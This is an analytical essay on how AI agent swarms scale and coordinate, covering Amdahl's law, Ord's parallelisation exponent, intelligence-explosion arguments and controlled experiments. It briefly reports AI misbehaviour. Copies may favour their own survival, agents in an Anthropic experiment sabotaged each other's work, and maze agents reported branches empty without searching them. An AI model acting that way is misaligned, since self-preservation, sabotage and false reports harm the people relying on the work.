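The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people struggle to achieve even the things they all want. Suppose each of 1,000 people can spend £10 to produce a benefit of £1,000, which the whole group shares equally. Each contributor gets back only £1 from their own £10, so a selfish person contributes nothing. But if everyone contributed, each would be £990 better off.

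Sotala argues that copies could escape this trap if their makers built them without self-interest. An agent that cared only about the group's total would make each contribution because it would raise that total by £990. The group would need no contracts or supervisors to enforce cooperation. Patel describes the same advantage as the absence of what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone hired to do a job has different aims from the employer.

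But copying does not itself remove self-interest. Two copies of a selfish mind may each prefer their own survival to the other's. Sotala also notes that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, because an agent must continue to exist to work towards it. The premise therefore depends on how developers train their models, and identical files are not enough to establish it.

An agent's goals come partly from its weights and partly from its context, including its user's instructions. Two copies of a model that act for the buyer and the seller of a house have the same weights but opposing goals. In one of Anthropic's experiments, copies with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work.

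A swarm with one owner can have one set of instructions, which supports the case for better coordination when a company runs its own agents. This covers most of what people now call swarms, but not the millions of agents that run the same model for different customers. Even a single owner has to divide up the work, and an agent told to make a program fast may undo the changes of another told to make it simple. People in different departments of a company have the same problem, even when nobody is selfish.

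Patel also thinks conflicting aims would become a bigger problem between his imagined firm and its owners, because the copies running the firm would know everything about it while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. A firm that worked like a single mind could lose touch with what customers want, and Patel thinks it would still need profits and losses to correct it.

### When a message is worth its cost

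Anthropic ends its account of multi-agent experiments by remarking that, for agents, "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". This challenges the whole argument that copies of a program might coordinate better than people. People hold meetings before they start work because an hour of talk can save weeks of building the wrong thing. An agent writes both messages and code one token at a time, so explaining a small repair to another agent can take as many tokens as making it.

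Anthropic gives no measurement to support the remark, but current prices show when it applies. Claude Opus 5 costs $25 per million tokens written and, according to Epoch AI, $6.25 per million for new text that it reads and stores for reuse. A 2,000-token briefing costs 5 cents to write and 1.25 cents for each agent that reads it, or 17.5 cents in all for ten readers. If it saves each reader 20,000 tokens of investigation, the swarm saves $5. At 500 tokens per reader, the swarm saves only 12.5 cents, which is 5 cents less than the briefing cost.

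A developer can also pass on context without writing anything, by starting a second agent from the first one's existing context, which programmers call forking. At Epoch AI's figure for recently read text, giving a new agent 100,000 tokens of context this way costs five cents, the same as writing a 2,000-token briefing, and no detail is lost. Human organisations have no equivalent. Anthropic's remark seems too pessimistic on this point, even though Anthropic itself mentions that agents can be forked at will.

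Forking only helps new agents, though. Suppose ten agents have already worked separately and each has built up 100,000 tokens of its own. To learn everything the others know, each agent must read 900,000 tokens, which costs about $5.60 per agent and leaves a million-token window full. Forking makes it cheap to share knowledge that is already in one place, but when a swarm's agents discover different things, the swarm needs to combine what they know, which is still expensive.

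Agents read, write and start work faster than people, so coordination can take a swarm less time than it takes a human group. But agents also do the rest of their work faster, so communication may take up just as large a share of their effort. The number of possible pairs grows with group size at the same rate for agents as for people. Only experiments that count the tokens used for messages can show whether the messages save more work than they require.

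## How much each additional agent adds

Adding agents can help a group finish the same work sooner or solve a problem it could not solve before, but it doesn't always do both. A hundred agents can check a hundred programs for a known type of fault a hundred times faster than one agent, because each program is a separate job. But if one agent would not recognise the fault even after days of work, a hundred copies of it may all miss the fault too. A swarm's speed is therefore weak evidence that it can solve harder problems.

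### Work that agents cannot split

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl observed that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. The same limit applies to agents. Suppose a task takes one agent 100 hours. Five hours of the work must be done in sequence, because each decision depends on the one before, and the other 95 can be split evenly among any number of agents. Ten agents need five hours for the sequential part and 9.5 for the rest, which makes them 6.9 times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents need 5.95 hours in total and are 16.8 times as fast. With 10,000 agents the 95 hours shrink to 34 seconds, but the sequential part still takes five hours, so the swarm is only about 20 times as fast.

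In general, if a share S of the work is sequential and N agents split the rest, the time falls from 1 to S + (1 − S)/N. The speed-up is therefore 1/(S + (1 − S)/N), which is Amdahl's law. As N grows, the speed-up approaches 1/S, or 20 when S is 5%. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 in the example saves less than an hour, whereas halving the sequential part would save two and a half hours.

A person often does the sequential part of the work. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* applies the formula to people who supervise agents, and quotes one who says they can only review so much. If someone has to approve every result before the work can continue, adding agents does not reduce the time they spend reading each one.

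Amdahl's law is optimistic in assuming that agents never repeat each other's work and need no time to communicate. But it also assumes a task of fixed size, which can make it too pessimistic. A company with more agents may give them more to do, and a search through 1,000 programs can keep more agents busy than a search through ten.

### The critical path

Tasks usually consist of steps, some of which have to wait for others, and few divide neatly into a sequential part and a parallel one. In this invented example, a company wants to repair a fault in a program and check whether its other programs have it too.

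| Step | Hours | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reproduce the fault | 1 | nothing |
| B. Search the logs | 4 | A |
| C. Read the code | 3 | A |
| D. Look for the fault in other programs | 4 | A |
| E. Write the repair | 2 | B and C |
| F. Test the repair | 2 | E |

One agent needs 16 hours. The longest chain of steps that depend on each other, called the critical path, is A, B, E and F. It takes nine hours, so no number of agents can finish sooner. Two agents can finish in nine hours, and adding a third would not make it faster. Once one of the two has reproduced the fault, it can search the logs, then write and test the repair, while the other reads the code and then looks at the other programs.

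Speeding up a step shortens the total time only if the step is on the critical path. Reading the code in one hour instead of three would leave the total at nine hours. Cutting the log search from four hours to one would reduce the total to eight, because the chain of steps that includes reading the code would then be the longest.

Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulated swarms on much larger graphs of this kind. The graphs imitate the search for a better recipe for training an AI model, in which researchers try changes and build on the ones that help. A typical graph has 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step is a variant of one in the layer above, and some steps combine several earlier ones. About five in six changes are improvements near the start, but only about one in three is in the deepest layer. The deepest steps also take ten times as long as the first.

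Chai gives each run two scores. Coverage is the share of steps that the agents have finished, which would suit a search for every fault in a program. The best score is the highest value among the finished steps, which suits the search for a recipe, where only the best result matters. In what Chai calls a standard swarm, a coordinator starts a new agent on an available step whenever an agent runs out of ready steps. He also describes recursive and adaptive swarms.

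His figures allow an estimate of how much extra agents could help with coverage. A chain from the top of the graph to the bottom has one step in each of 17 layers. Each step takes 1 to 10 units of time, with an average of 5.5, so a chain takes 93.5 units on average. One agent would need roughly 3,000 units to do all the steps in the graph. Even with unlimited agents, a swarm could therefore work only about 30 times as fast as a single agent.

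The best recipe is usually near the bottom, 94% of the way down in graphs of this size. Extra agents cannot shorten the chain that leads to it, but they can follow more chains at once, which helps because nobody knows in advance which chain is right.

Independent agents have a different advantage in Chai's model. Because they start separately, each explores its own graph, and some graphs are more promising than others. The best recipe in a typical graph scores about 0.83, and about one graph in six contains a recipe that scores at least 0.95. If six independent agents each had time to explore a whole graph, the chance that at least one of them could find such a recipe would be 1 − (5/6)^6, or 67%. A swarm of six on a single graph would finish exploring it much sooner, but five times out of six it would find nothing that good. A company might therefore prefer independent agents if it has plenty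 of time and a swarm if it is in a hurry.

Chai concludes that, under suitable conditions, simulation can roughly predict the best structure for a swarm and how its results grow with its size. He fitted the shape of his graphs to two real searches, one for a language model and one for an image generator. The best recipe lay 94% and 92% of the way down in the real searches, and 94% and 88% of the way down in simulated graphs of the same sizes. The simulated graphs match this kind of trial-and-error research well, but there is less reason to think that a mathematical proof has the same shape.

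### Ord's parallelisation exponent

Inference scaling means improving a trained model's results by giving it more computing power while it works. The extra power can be used for longer reasoning by one agent, many independent attempts, or agents that exchange results as they go. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises *Swarm Scaling*, a post in which the philosopher Toby Ord treats swarms as a form of inference scaling and asks how many tokens a single agent would need to match them.

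Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. He expresses this with an exponent, λ (lambda), where N agents using T tokens each achieve what one agent would with N^λ × T tokens. If λ were 1, the agents would achieve as much as one agent using all their tokens, and if it were 0, extra agents would add nothing. Ord's estimate puts λ between 0.48 and 0.70, since 10^0.48 is about 3 and 10^0.70 is about 5.

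With λ at 0.5, N^λ is the square root of N. Four agents running at the same time then do the work of two, so they finish in half the time one agent would take. Each uses half as many tokens as that one agent, so together they use twice as many. A hundred agents do the work of ten, so they finish in a tenth of the time and use ten times the tokens. Ord concludes that speed is the main reason to use a swarm.

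| Agents | Times as fast, λ = 0.5 | Times the tokens, λ = 0.5 | Times as fast by Amdahl's law, 5% sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 16.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

The second agent adds 41% of what the first did, the hundredth adds 5% and the ten-thousandth adds 0.5%. The exact value of λ matters a great deal for large swarms because its effect compounds with every tenfold increase in agents. Ord estimates that 10,000 agents are worth between 81 and 625 times the tokens of one agent.

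That range rests on the big assumption that Ord's formula holds for 10,000 agents. Clark's summary describes only one swarm, which has four agents, and doesn't name the models or tasks behind the estimate. In small swarms, it is hard to tell whether speed-up follows Ord's formula or has a fixed limit. If 24% of a task is sequential, Amdahl's law gives ten agents a speed-up of 3.2, the same as λ = 0.5 does. With 10,000 agents, however, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only about 4, while λ = 0.5 gives 100.

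Economists use the same exponent for human researchers and call the losses "stepping on toes". Ord finds that swarms behave much like human teams in this respect. In a study of GitHub projects by Gote and colleagues, a team twice the size produced 40% to 56% more in total, which corresponds to a λ between 0.49 and 0.64. This is almost the same as Ord's range, but the comparison is rough because lines of code from volunteers are a very different measure. If the similarity is real, copies of a program lose about as much to coordination as people do.

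A λ below 1 also means that a swarm does worse than a single agent with the same total budget. If four agents split one agent's token budget equally and λ is 0.5, they achieve only what the one agent would with half the budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) calls spending a fixed budget on a stronger agent "scaling up" and spending it on more agents "scaling out". By Ord's estimate, scaling up achieves more, at least until the single agent fills its context window or can no longer make good use of more tokens.

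Some of the loss comes from communication. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026), swarms of Codex agents solved programming problems on a limited budget. A swarm that ran as many agents as possible at once was fast, but it spent so much on messages that it ran out of budget early, and its code was no more accurate. A swarm that considered its remaining budget before adding agents used its money better. *Avalon-M1* (2026) fitted power laws like Ord's to organisations of agents, and found that their code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while their public messages grew faster.

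These losses may not be permanent, since Jha and colleagues trained their agents to work together, and Clark thinks better coordination could raise the returns. Some work already suits large swarms. When Anthropic had its swarm search for software flaws over a long period, the swarm kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. This shows steady returns on more time and doesn't measure the returns on more agents, but λ could be close to 1 when software has many separate flaws to find.

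### Naam's case that agents add speed but little intelligence

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that running more agents at once mainly helps to solve many problems sooner. It adds much less to their ability to solve harder problems, which is what he means by intelligence. The gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may even stop, so he finds it hard to see how even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest ones.

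Naam compares curves from real experiments with those in theoretical models of AI research, first for 100 agents and then for a billion. To put them on one scale, he counts each curve's gain from one agent to ten as one unit. A billion agents reach nine units if every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, but about 14,600 if the gain follows Ord's formula with λ at 0.5. Naam finds that the curves from experiments fall far below those from theory. There are no experiments with a billion agents, so at that size he is comparing one extrapolation with another.

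Other researchers have also found or assumed curves that level off. According to *Avalon-M1*, Qian and colleagues connected more than a thousand agents and found that the agents' results followed a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then flattens. The paper also cites Kim and colleagues' finding that coordination adds less the better a single agent performs alone. If that holds, swarms of stronger future models would gain less from coordination.

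*AIRA_2* (2026), about a system of AI research agents, fits a formula for how well N subagents do in time t:

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, β and γ are estimated from the data. Because N is inside a logarithm, each doubling of a large group adds about the same amount to g. Equal increases in g then add less and less to the score P, which rises from 50 to 67 when g goes from 1 to 2, but only from 80 to 83 when g goes from 4 to 5. The researchers chose a formula that had to have diminishing returns and approach 100, so it can be used to estimate how quickly returns diminish but not to show that they must. This makes it weaker support for Naam than it appears.

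Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens were the only change, this would correspond to an exponent of about 0.1, far below Ord's estimate. But OpenAI's experiments also need computing power, which more tokens can't supply, and researchers may have used many of the tokens to improve each experiment or do other work. The figures show that research output can grow much more slowly than AI activity, but they don't measure λ.

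The best counterexample is a physics paper, *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents were asked to improve theoretical designs for an exotic state of electrons that could be useful in quantum computers. The state survives only at extremely low temperatures because its energy gap, the energy needed to disturb it, is very small. The agents looked for designs with a larger gap, and a program calculated each design's gap.

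From one starting design, six isolated agents increased the gap by factors of 1.1 to 3.2, while the strongest swarm reached 10.8. From another, three of the six isolated agents never found a valid design. The best of the other three reached 11.5, and the strongest swarm reached 16.3. Each swarm agent used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. The researchers conclude that the swarm's advantage did not come from a larger budget, but a swarm of 18 could have used far more tokens in total than any isolated agent.

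The researchers followed one swarm of 18 agents in detail. One agent increased the gap by a factor of 1.3, and another raised the factor to 2.4. A third combined what six agents had found to reach 2.9, then pushed the search to its limits and reached 10.56. In the first two hours, the 18 agents tried 38 different strategies, about two per agent, while two isolated agents tried six, or three per agent. The swarm's wider search may therefore only reflect its size. The way the swarm combined ideas is more convincing evidence that communication helped. Large gains required changing two kinds of setting together, which the swarm did in 45% of its attempts and the isolated agents did in fewer than 1% of theirs.

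This suggests that a swarm can solve a problem that its members would not solve alone, at least when different agents find different parts of the answer. The physics problem also had a quick, reliable test, so the agents could tell which ideas were worth passing on. But Downes quotes the opposite result from the SwarmWorld experiment, where interaction did little to help agents find a single record-setting object.

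The 10,000-agent proof of the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a very large swarm can solve a famous problem. But according to *Avalon-M1*, nobody tried a single agent on it, so the proof can't show whether one agent would have solved it with more time. If so, the swarm added speed rather than intelligence, in Naam's sense.

Naam says he will revise his view as evidence arrives, and that newly released data from Anthropic is a natural test of it. A breakthrough in how well agents divide up problems would weaken his case considerably, though he suspects the structure of machine-learning problems may limit how well they can be divided.

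### What the curves imply for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and progress keeps accelerating. Whether it happens depends partly on λ. Suppose researchers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling takes 1.3 times as much work as the last. If λ is 0.5, twice as many AI researchers make progress 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 92% as long as the last and progress accelerates. If λ is 0.3, they make progress only 1.23 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 6% longer than the last and progress slows down.

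Ord had hoped λ would turn out lower, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Naam thinks one is unlikely soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Ord and Naam can disagree this much about similar curves because they measure different things. Suppose a single agent solves 40% of a set of hard problems, and each tenfold increase in its tokens adds ten percentage points. If λ is 0.5, each tenfold increase in agents adds five points, so 10,000 agents solve 60%. Ord would measure how many tokens a single agent needs to match the swarm, which is 100 times as many as before. Naam would measure the increase in problems solved, which is only 20 percentage points for 10,000 times as many agents. Both measures are correct, but Ord's makes the swarm look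 more impressive.

Which measure matters depends on what holds AI research back. If progress mostly takes a lot of work that current agents can already do, such as running and comparing experiments, a swarm worth 100 agents' work is a huge help and Ord's measure is the right one. If progress needs ideas that no current agent is likely to have, Naam's measure is better. Research surely needs both, but nobody has measured how much of each.

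In standard growth models, every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. The economist Phil Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulation of the factory, would let more of them work at once, but at any given moment there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful.

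According to Trammell, the outcome depends mainly on how quickly technology raises that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, though it takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

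Trammell expects the limit to jump when AI researchers replace human ones, since agents can share code and results without years of training. But he thinks the similarity of today's agents is a severe handicap, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This is a good reason to doubt that λ stays the same as a swarm of copies grows.

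To help settle the question, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far developers can raise that limit.

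## Controlled tests of whether communication helps

One of the early results that made swarms look promising was not properly controlled, because Anthropic's 2025 research system used far more tokens than the single agent it beat. Later experiments gave the group and the single agent the same budget, added a comparison group of agents that worked independently, or did both. In these tests, communication usually helped a group of agents, but a single agent with the whole budget often did just as well.

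### Five arrangements with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the experiment behind the figures that Huxiu cites. The researchers, who work at Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked in five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the system joined together without comparing them
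- an orchestrator with workers
- peers who debated in rounds
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers

Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions, and an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. The groups in the main experiment had at most four agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the models, for four of the arrangements and five of the task types.

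| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Repairing software | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

On financial analysis, the group with an orchestrator solved 80.8% more tasks than the single agent. This work is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation, another can read the company's filings and a third can assess its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. But most of the gain did not need communication. The best group's success rate was 28 percentage points higher than the single agent's, and that of independent agents was already 20 points higher.

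In the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the right places and made the wall. An orchestrator split the same job among three agents. One looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third did any necessary work. The messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

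Whether communication helped therefore depends on the comparison. Groups with an orchestrator or a debate did better than independent agents on all five kinds of task in the table. The better of the two did much better than the single agent on one kind of task, slightly better on two and worse on the other two. On the sixth kind, command-line tasks, the independent agents solved 35%, the single agent 34% and the group with an orchestrator 28%.

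The independent agents were a weak control, though, because the system joined their answers without a vote. One agent's correct answer could end up beside another's wrong one. Voting on the answers or testing each one would probably have helped them.

### Errors and the 45% rule

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on what the agents wrote, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, which failed about half the time. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between the arrangements, the amplification figure on its own did not predict how well a group did.

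An orchestrator did catch some mistakes. In 24.1% of cases, independent agents overlooked a fact they had already established, compared with 8.3% for groups with an orchestrator. But more elaborate coordination caused other mistakes. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures affected 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid.

The most robust result is that adding more agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. One reason is that an agent succeeding 90% of the time can improve by only ten points, while the overhead of communication stays the same. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that on two of the tests, the threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of 16 combinations of model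 and test (94%).

The same article calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right. Each of those 16 cases rests on only 20 tasks, so its score could easily be off by 20 points. The study's own averages also include exceptions to the rule. Debating peers did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where the single agent already solved 63% of tasks, while an orchestrator did worse than a single agent on the command line, where the single agent solved only 34%. The researchers' full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of new cases but explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Their earlier finding that groups struggle with tasks involving many tools weakened once they allowed for having tested only six kinds of task.

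The small token budget is a bigger reason for caution. Each attempt was limited to 4,800 tokens. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, which left about 670 tokens a turn, while the hybrid groups averaged 44.3 turns, which left about 108. Kim and colleagues project that ten agents would need 157 turns, leaving about 31 tokens a turn, barely enough for a sentence. Groups with millions of tokens would have much more room for messages.

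The budgets may not have matched. The study reports that the single agent and the groups with an orchestrator succeeded about equally often, but that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. That would mean the groups used about three times as many tokens. If so, their losses are worse than they look, and their gain on financial analysis is less impressive.

In a smaller test with up to nine agents, groups running the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Debating groups running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. The researchers also tried mixing models, which might have helped if copies of one model struggle because they think too much alike, as Trammell suggests. Mixed groups with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below groups using only the stronger model. Mixed groups of debating peers gained two points, mostly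 because of their stronger members.

### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws had a far larger budget. The swarm found 266 flaws, using about 102,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents found 21, using about 310,000 per flaw.

But roughly half the swarm's flaws, about 133, lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Dividing all the swarm's 27 million tokens among the other 133 gives about 203,000 tokens for each flaw in the core. That is still a third less than the independent agents used, but the difference could easily be luck. At the swarm's rate, the independent agents would have found 32 flaws in the core with their 6.5 million tokens, instead of 21.

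Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore have come from letting agents choose where to look. Independent agents could do this too, though without a forum many of them might pick the same promising files. Anthropic did not test independent agents with that freedom, so its experiment can't separate the benefit of the forum from the benefit of a wider search. The model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

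The swarm found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, as well as 254 that they missed. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the independent agents added only nine flaws to the swarm's total. They used 6.5 million tokens, or about 720,000 for each added flaw. The swarm was still finding flaws at a steady rate, so it would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens. The independent agents would be worth adding only if the flaws they alone can find are unusually serious.

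The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, or 57%. If the 133 flaws it found in the core directories are also 57% of the total there, the directories contain about 233, and both methods missed about 90 of them. The true number is probably higher, because both methods are likely to miss flaws that are hard to find. With so many left, agents that search separately don't often find the same flaw, so there is less duplicated work for communication to prevent.

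### Building one program together

Building a program is harder to share than finding flaws, because one agent's change can break another's work, whereas an agent that misses a flaw doesn't stop the others. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each swarm had a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours. Anthropic told some swarms to form teams, told others which teams to form, and in a third set made one agent the chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference.

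All the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and thinks the models still need a lot of human direction on such projects.

The models did differ in how they worked together. An agent proposes a change to a shared repository with a pull request, and merging the request adds the change to the program. Swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests as they grew from 10 agents to 80. The share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

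Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Anthropic scored each agent from zero to one on how much other agents had written in the files it worked on, giving more weight to files that were mostly the agent's own. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent kept its files almost entirely to itself. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, merged most of its changes and also shared code.

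Anthropic didn't have a single agent or a group of independent agents build the same game, so the test can't show whether working together was worth the effort. Teamwork doesn't seem to have been worth it for pairs of agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang, who found that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

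*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a setting where agents were told to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so. A model's capability did not predict how cooperative it was. If cooperation doesn't come with general ability, developers may have to train it directly.

### Kimi K2.5's trained orchestrator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator that directs subagents. It used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward, and the subagents did not change during training. According to the *Kimi K2.5* announcement, the model can direct up to 100 subagents through up to 1,500 steps, and it decides for itself how to divide the work.

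According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, the orchestrator's reward had three parts. The first was for running subagents in parallel, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything in sequence. The second depended on whether the subagents finished their assignments, which discouraged the orchestrator from starting many of them needlessly. The third depended on the quality of the answer.

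Training also measured how long a task took by its longest chain of steps, like the critical path of a project. If the orchestrator takes two steps and its three subagents, working in parallel, take 10, 12 and 50, the longest chain is 52 steps. Splitting the subagents' work evenly, at 24 steps each, reduces the chain to 26 without changing the total work. This measure therefore rewards the orchestrator for dividing a task into parts of similar size.

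The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It also did better on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The scores in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card show where the gain came from:

| Arrangement | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.6 |
| Single agent that manages its context | 74.9 |
| Swarm | 78.4 |

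The swarm scored 17.8 points higher than the plain single agent, but a single agent that managed what it kept in its context window scored 14.3 points higher, so the swarm beat that agent by only 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which asks for long lists of facts, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0.

Even these smaller gains may partly come from allowing more steps. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a guide to the model by the software company Morph, the orchestrator could take 15 steps on BrowseComp and each subagent could take 100, so an orchestrator with ten subagents would have 1,015 steps in total. The reported scores also don't include any for a group of independent agents. Kimi K2.5 is good evidence that training can make an orchestrator much faster, but weaker evidence that it improves the answers.

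A single agent can also use many tokens, because it rereads its whole context at every step. Bhabra's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a security audit of about 2.4 million tokens of code. A single agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover 7% of the code, and 95% of those were text it had already read. A swarm modelled on Moonshot's audited the code with 5.6 million tokens. The comparison is weak, since the two sides ran different models, the single agent was stopped before it finished, and Bhabra doesn't say which found more real flaws. But it shows that the meaning of a "matched budget" depends on whether text counts again each time an agent reads it.

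### Training agents to share what they know

Kimi K2.5's subagents report only to the orchestrator. In the *s³* paper of November 2026, Jha and colleagues instead trained whole teams of four equals to decide when to send and read messages. They used small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights.

Eight teams attempted each problem separately, and every member of a team received the same reward:

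R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one member reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its tokens earns 0.875, and a team that fails earns 0. Training then raised the probability of everything that members of the better teams wrote and lowered it for the worse teams, without assigning credit to individual members.

In the numbers task, each agent received one number between 1 and 99, and at least one agent had to list all the numbers in order, which required hearing from everyone else. In the maze task, each agent explored its own copy of the same maze, starting from the same room. The maze branched three ways at three successive junctions, so the exit was at one of 27 dead ends. Any agent could find it alone, but exploring the whole maze took up to 780 moves, usually too many for one agent to make.

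The researchers compared the teams with several controls. The most important was a group of agents that had trained alone on the same mazes, with the same number of attempts and the same tokens per agent. This group succeeded if any member found the exit. The table gives success rates for four agents on problems they had not seen in training.

| How the agents trained | Numbers | Maze |
|---|---|---|
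| With messages and a shared reward | 93% | 90% |
| With messages and individual rewards | 13% | 91% |
| By imitating successful teams | 35% | not tested |
| With a shared reward but no messages | not tested | 70% |
| Alone | not tested | 80% |

On the numbers task, success rose from 2% before training to 93% after it. By the end of training, a typical agent announced its number to everyone once, before reading anything. Most of the remaining failures were copying mistakes by agents that had already received every number.

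Agents with individual rewards learned to keep quiet, because an agent's own number is useful only to its teammates and sending it gains the agent nothing. Late in training, agents that never sent a message gave the right answer more often than agents that did (5.6% of the time compared with 1.8%), but their teams succeeded less often. Olson described the same problem in human groups. Here it arose among copies of the same model, and the shared reward solved it.

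In the maze, each agent earned its own reward for finding the exit, and messages from other agents helped it get there, so individual rewards worked just as well.

### How much messages helped in the maze

Teams with messages beat teams without them by 19 points in the maze, but this overstates the value of communication. The teams without messages had started from a model trained on examples full of messages, and then could no longer send any. They tended to crowd through the first door on the list, and did badly when the exit was behind the third. Agents that had trained alone spread fairly evenly over the three doors without any messages. Teams with messages beat these agents by only nine points, and that lead did not pass the paper's strictest test of statistical significance.

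Communication also caused some failures. Agents sometimes reported that a branch was empty without searching all of it. In about a third of the failed teams, an agent had read a false report about the branch that contained the exit. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

The paper describes its agents as learning to organise themselves with no predefined structure. That description fits the numbers task better than the maze, because the researchers showed the models scripted examples before the maze training. In those examples, agents claimed branches and reported dead ends, and the trained agents kept using those two kinds of message. Teams trained without the examples found the exit only 14% of the time, slightly less often than agents trained alone without examples.

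### More agents than in training

Jha and colleagues also tested the trained models in groups of up to 16. On the numbers task, their success rate fell to about 55% with eight agents and 18% with twelve, while the best control reached about 2% with eight and no control succeeded with twelve. Every method did poorly with sixteen.

Success fell more steeply than it would have if larger teams had only had more numbers to collect. If one agent in a team of four collects everything and succeeds 93% of the time, each of the three transfers must work about 98% of the time. At that reliability, a team of eight would succeed about 85% of the time and a team of twelve about 77%. Each transfer must have become less reliable as the teams grew, perhaps because agents had more messages to keep track of.

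In the maze, larger groups made communication less useful:

| Agents | Lead of communicating teams over agents that had trained alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 points |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The communicating teams' lead with six agents passed the stricter test. From eight agents on, the lead disappeared because independent agents found the exit almost every time. Late in training, an agent working alone succeeded in about 39% of its attempts. If 16 such attempts were unrelated, all of them would fail only about once in 2,500 mazes. Communication might have helped more in a harder maze. Team-trained agents also did worse than solo-trained ones when they had to work alone (first row). Communicating teams did not use their tokens significantly more efficiently at any size.

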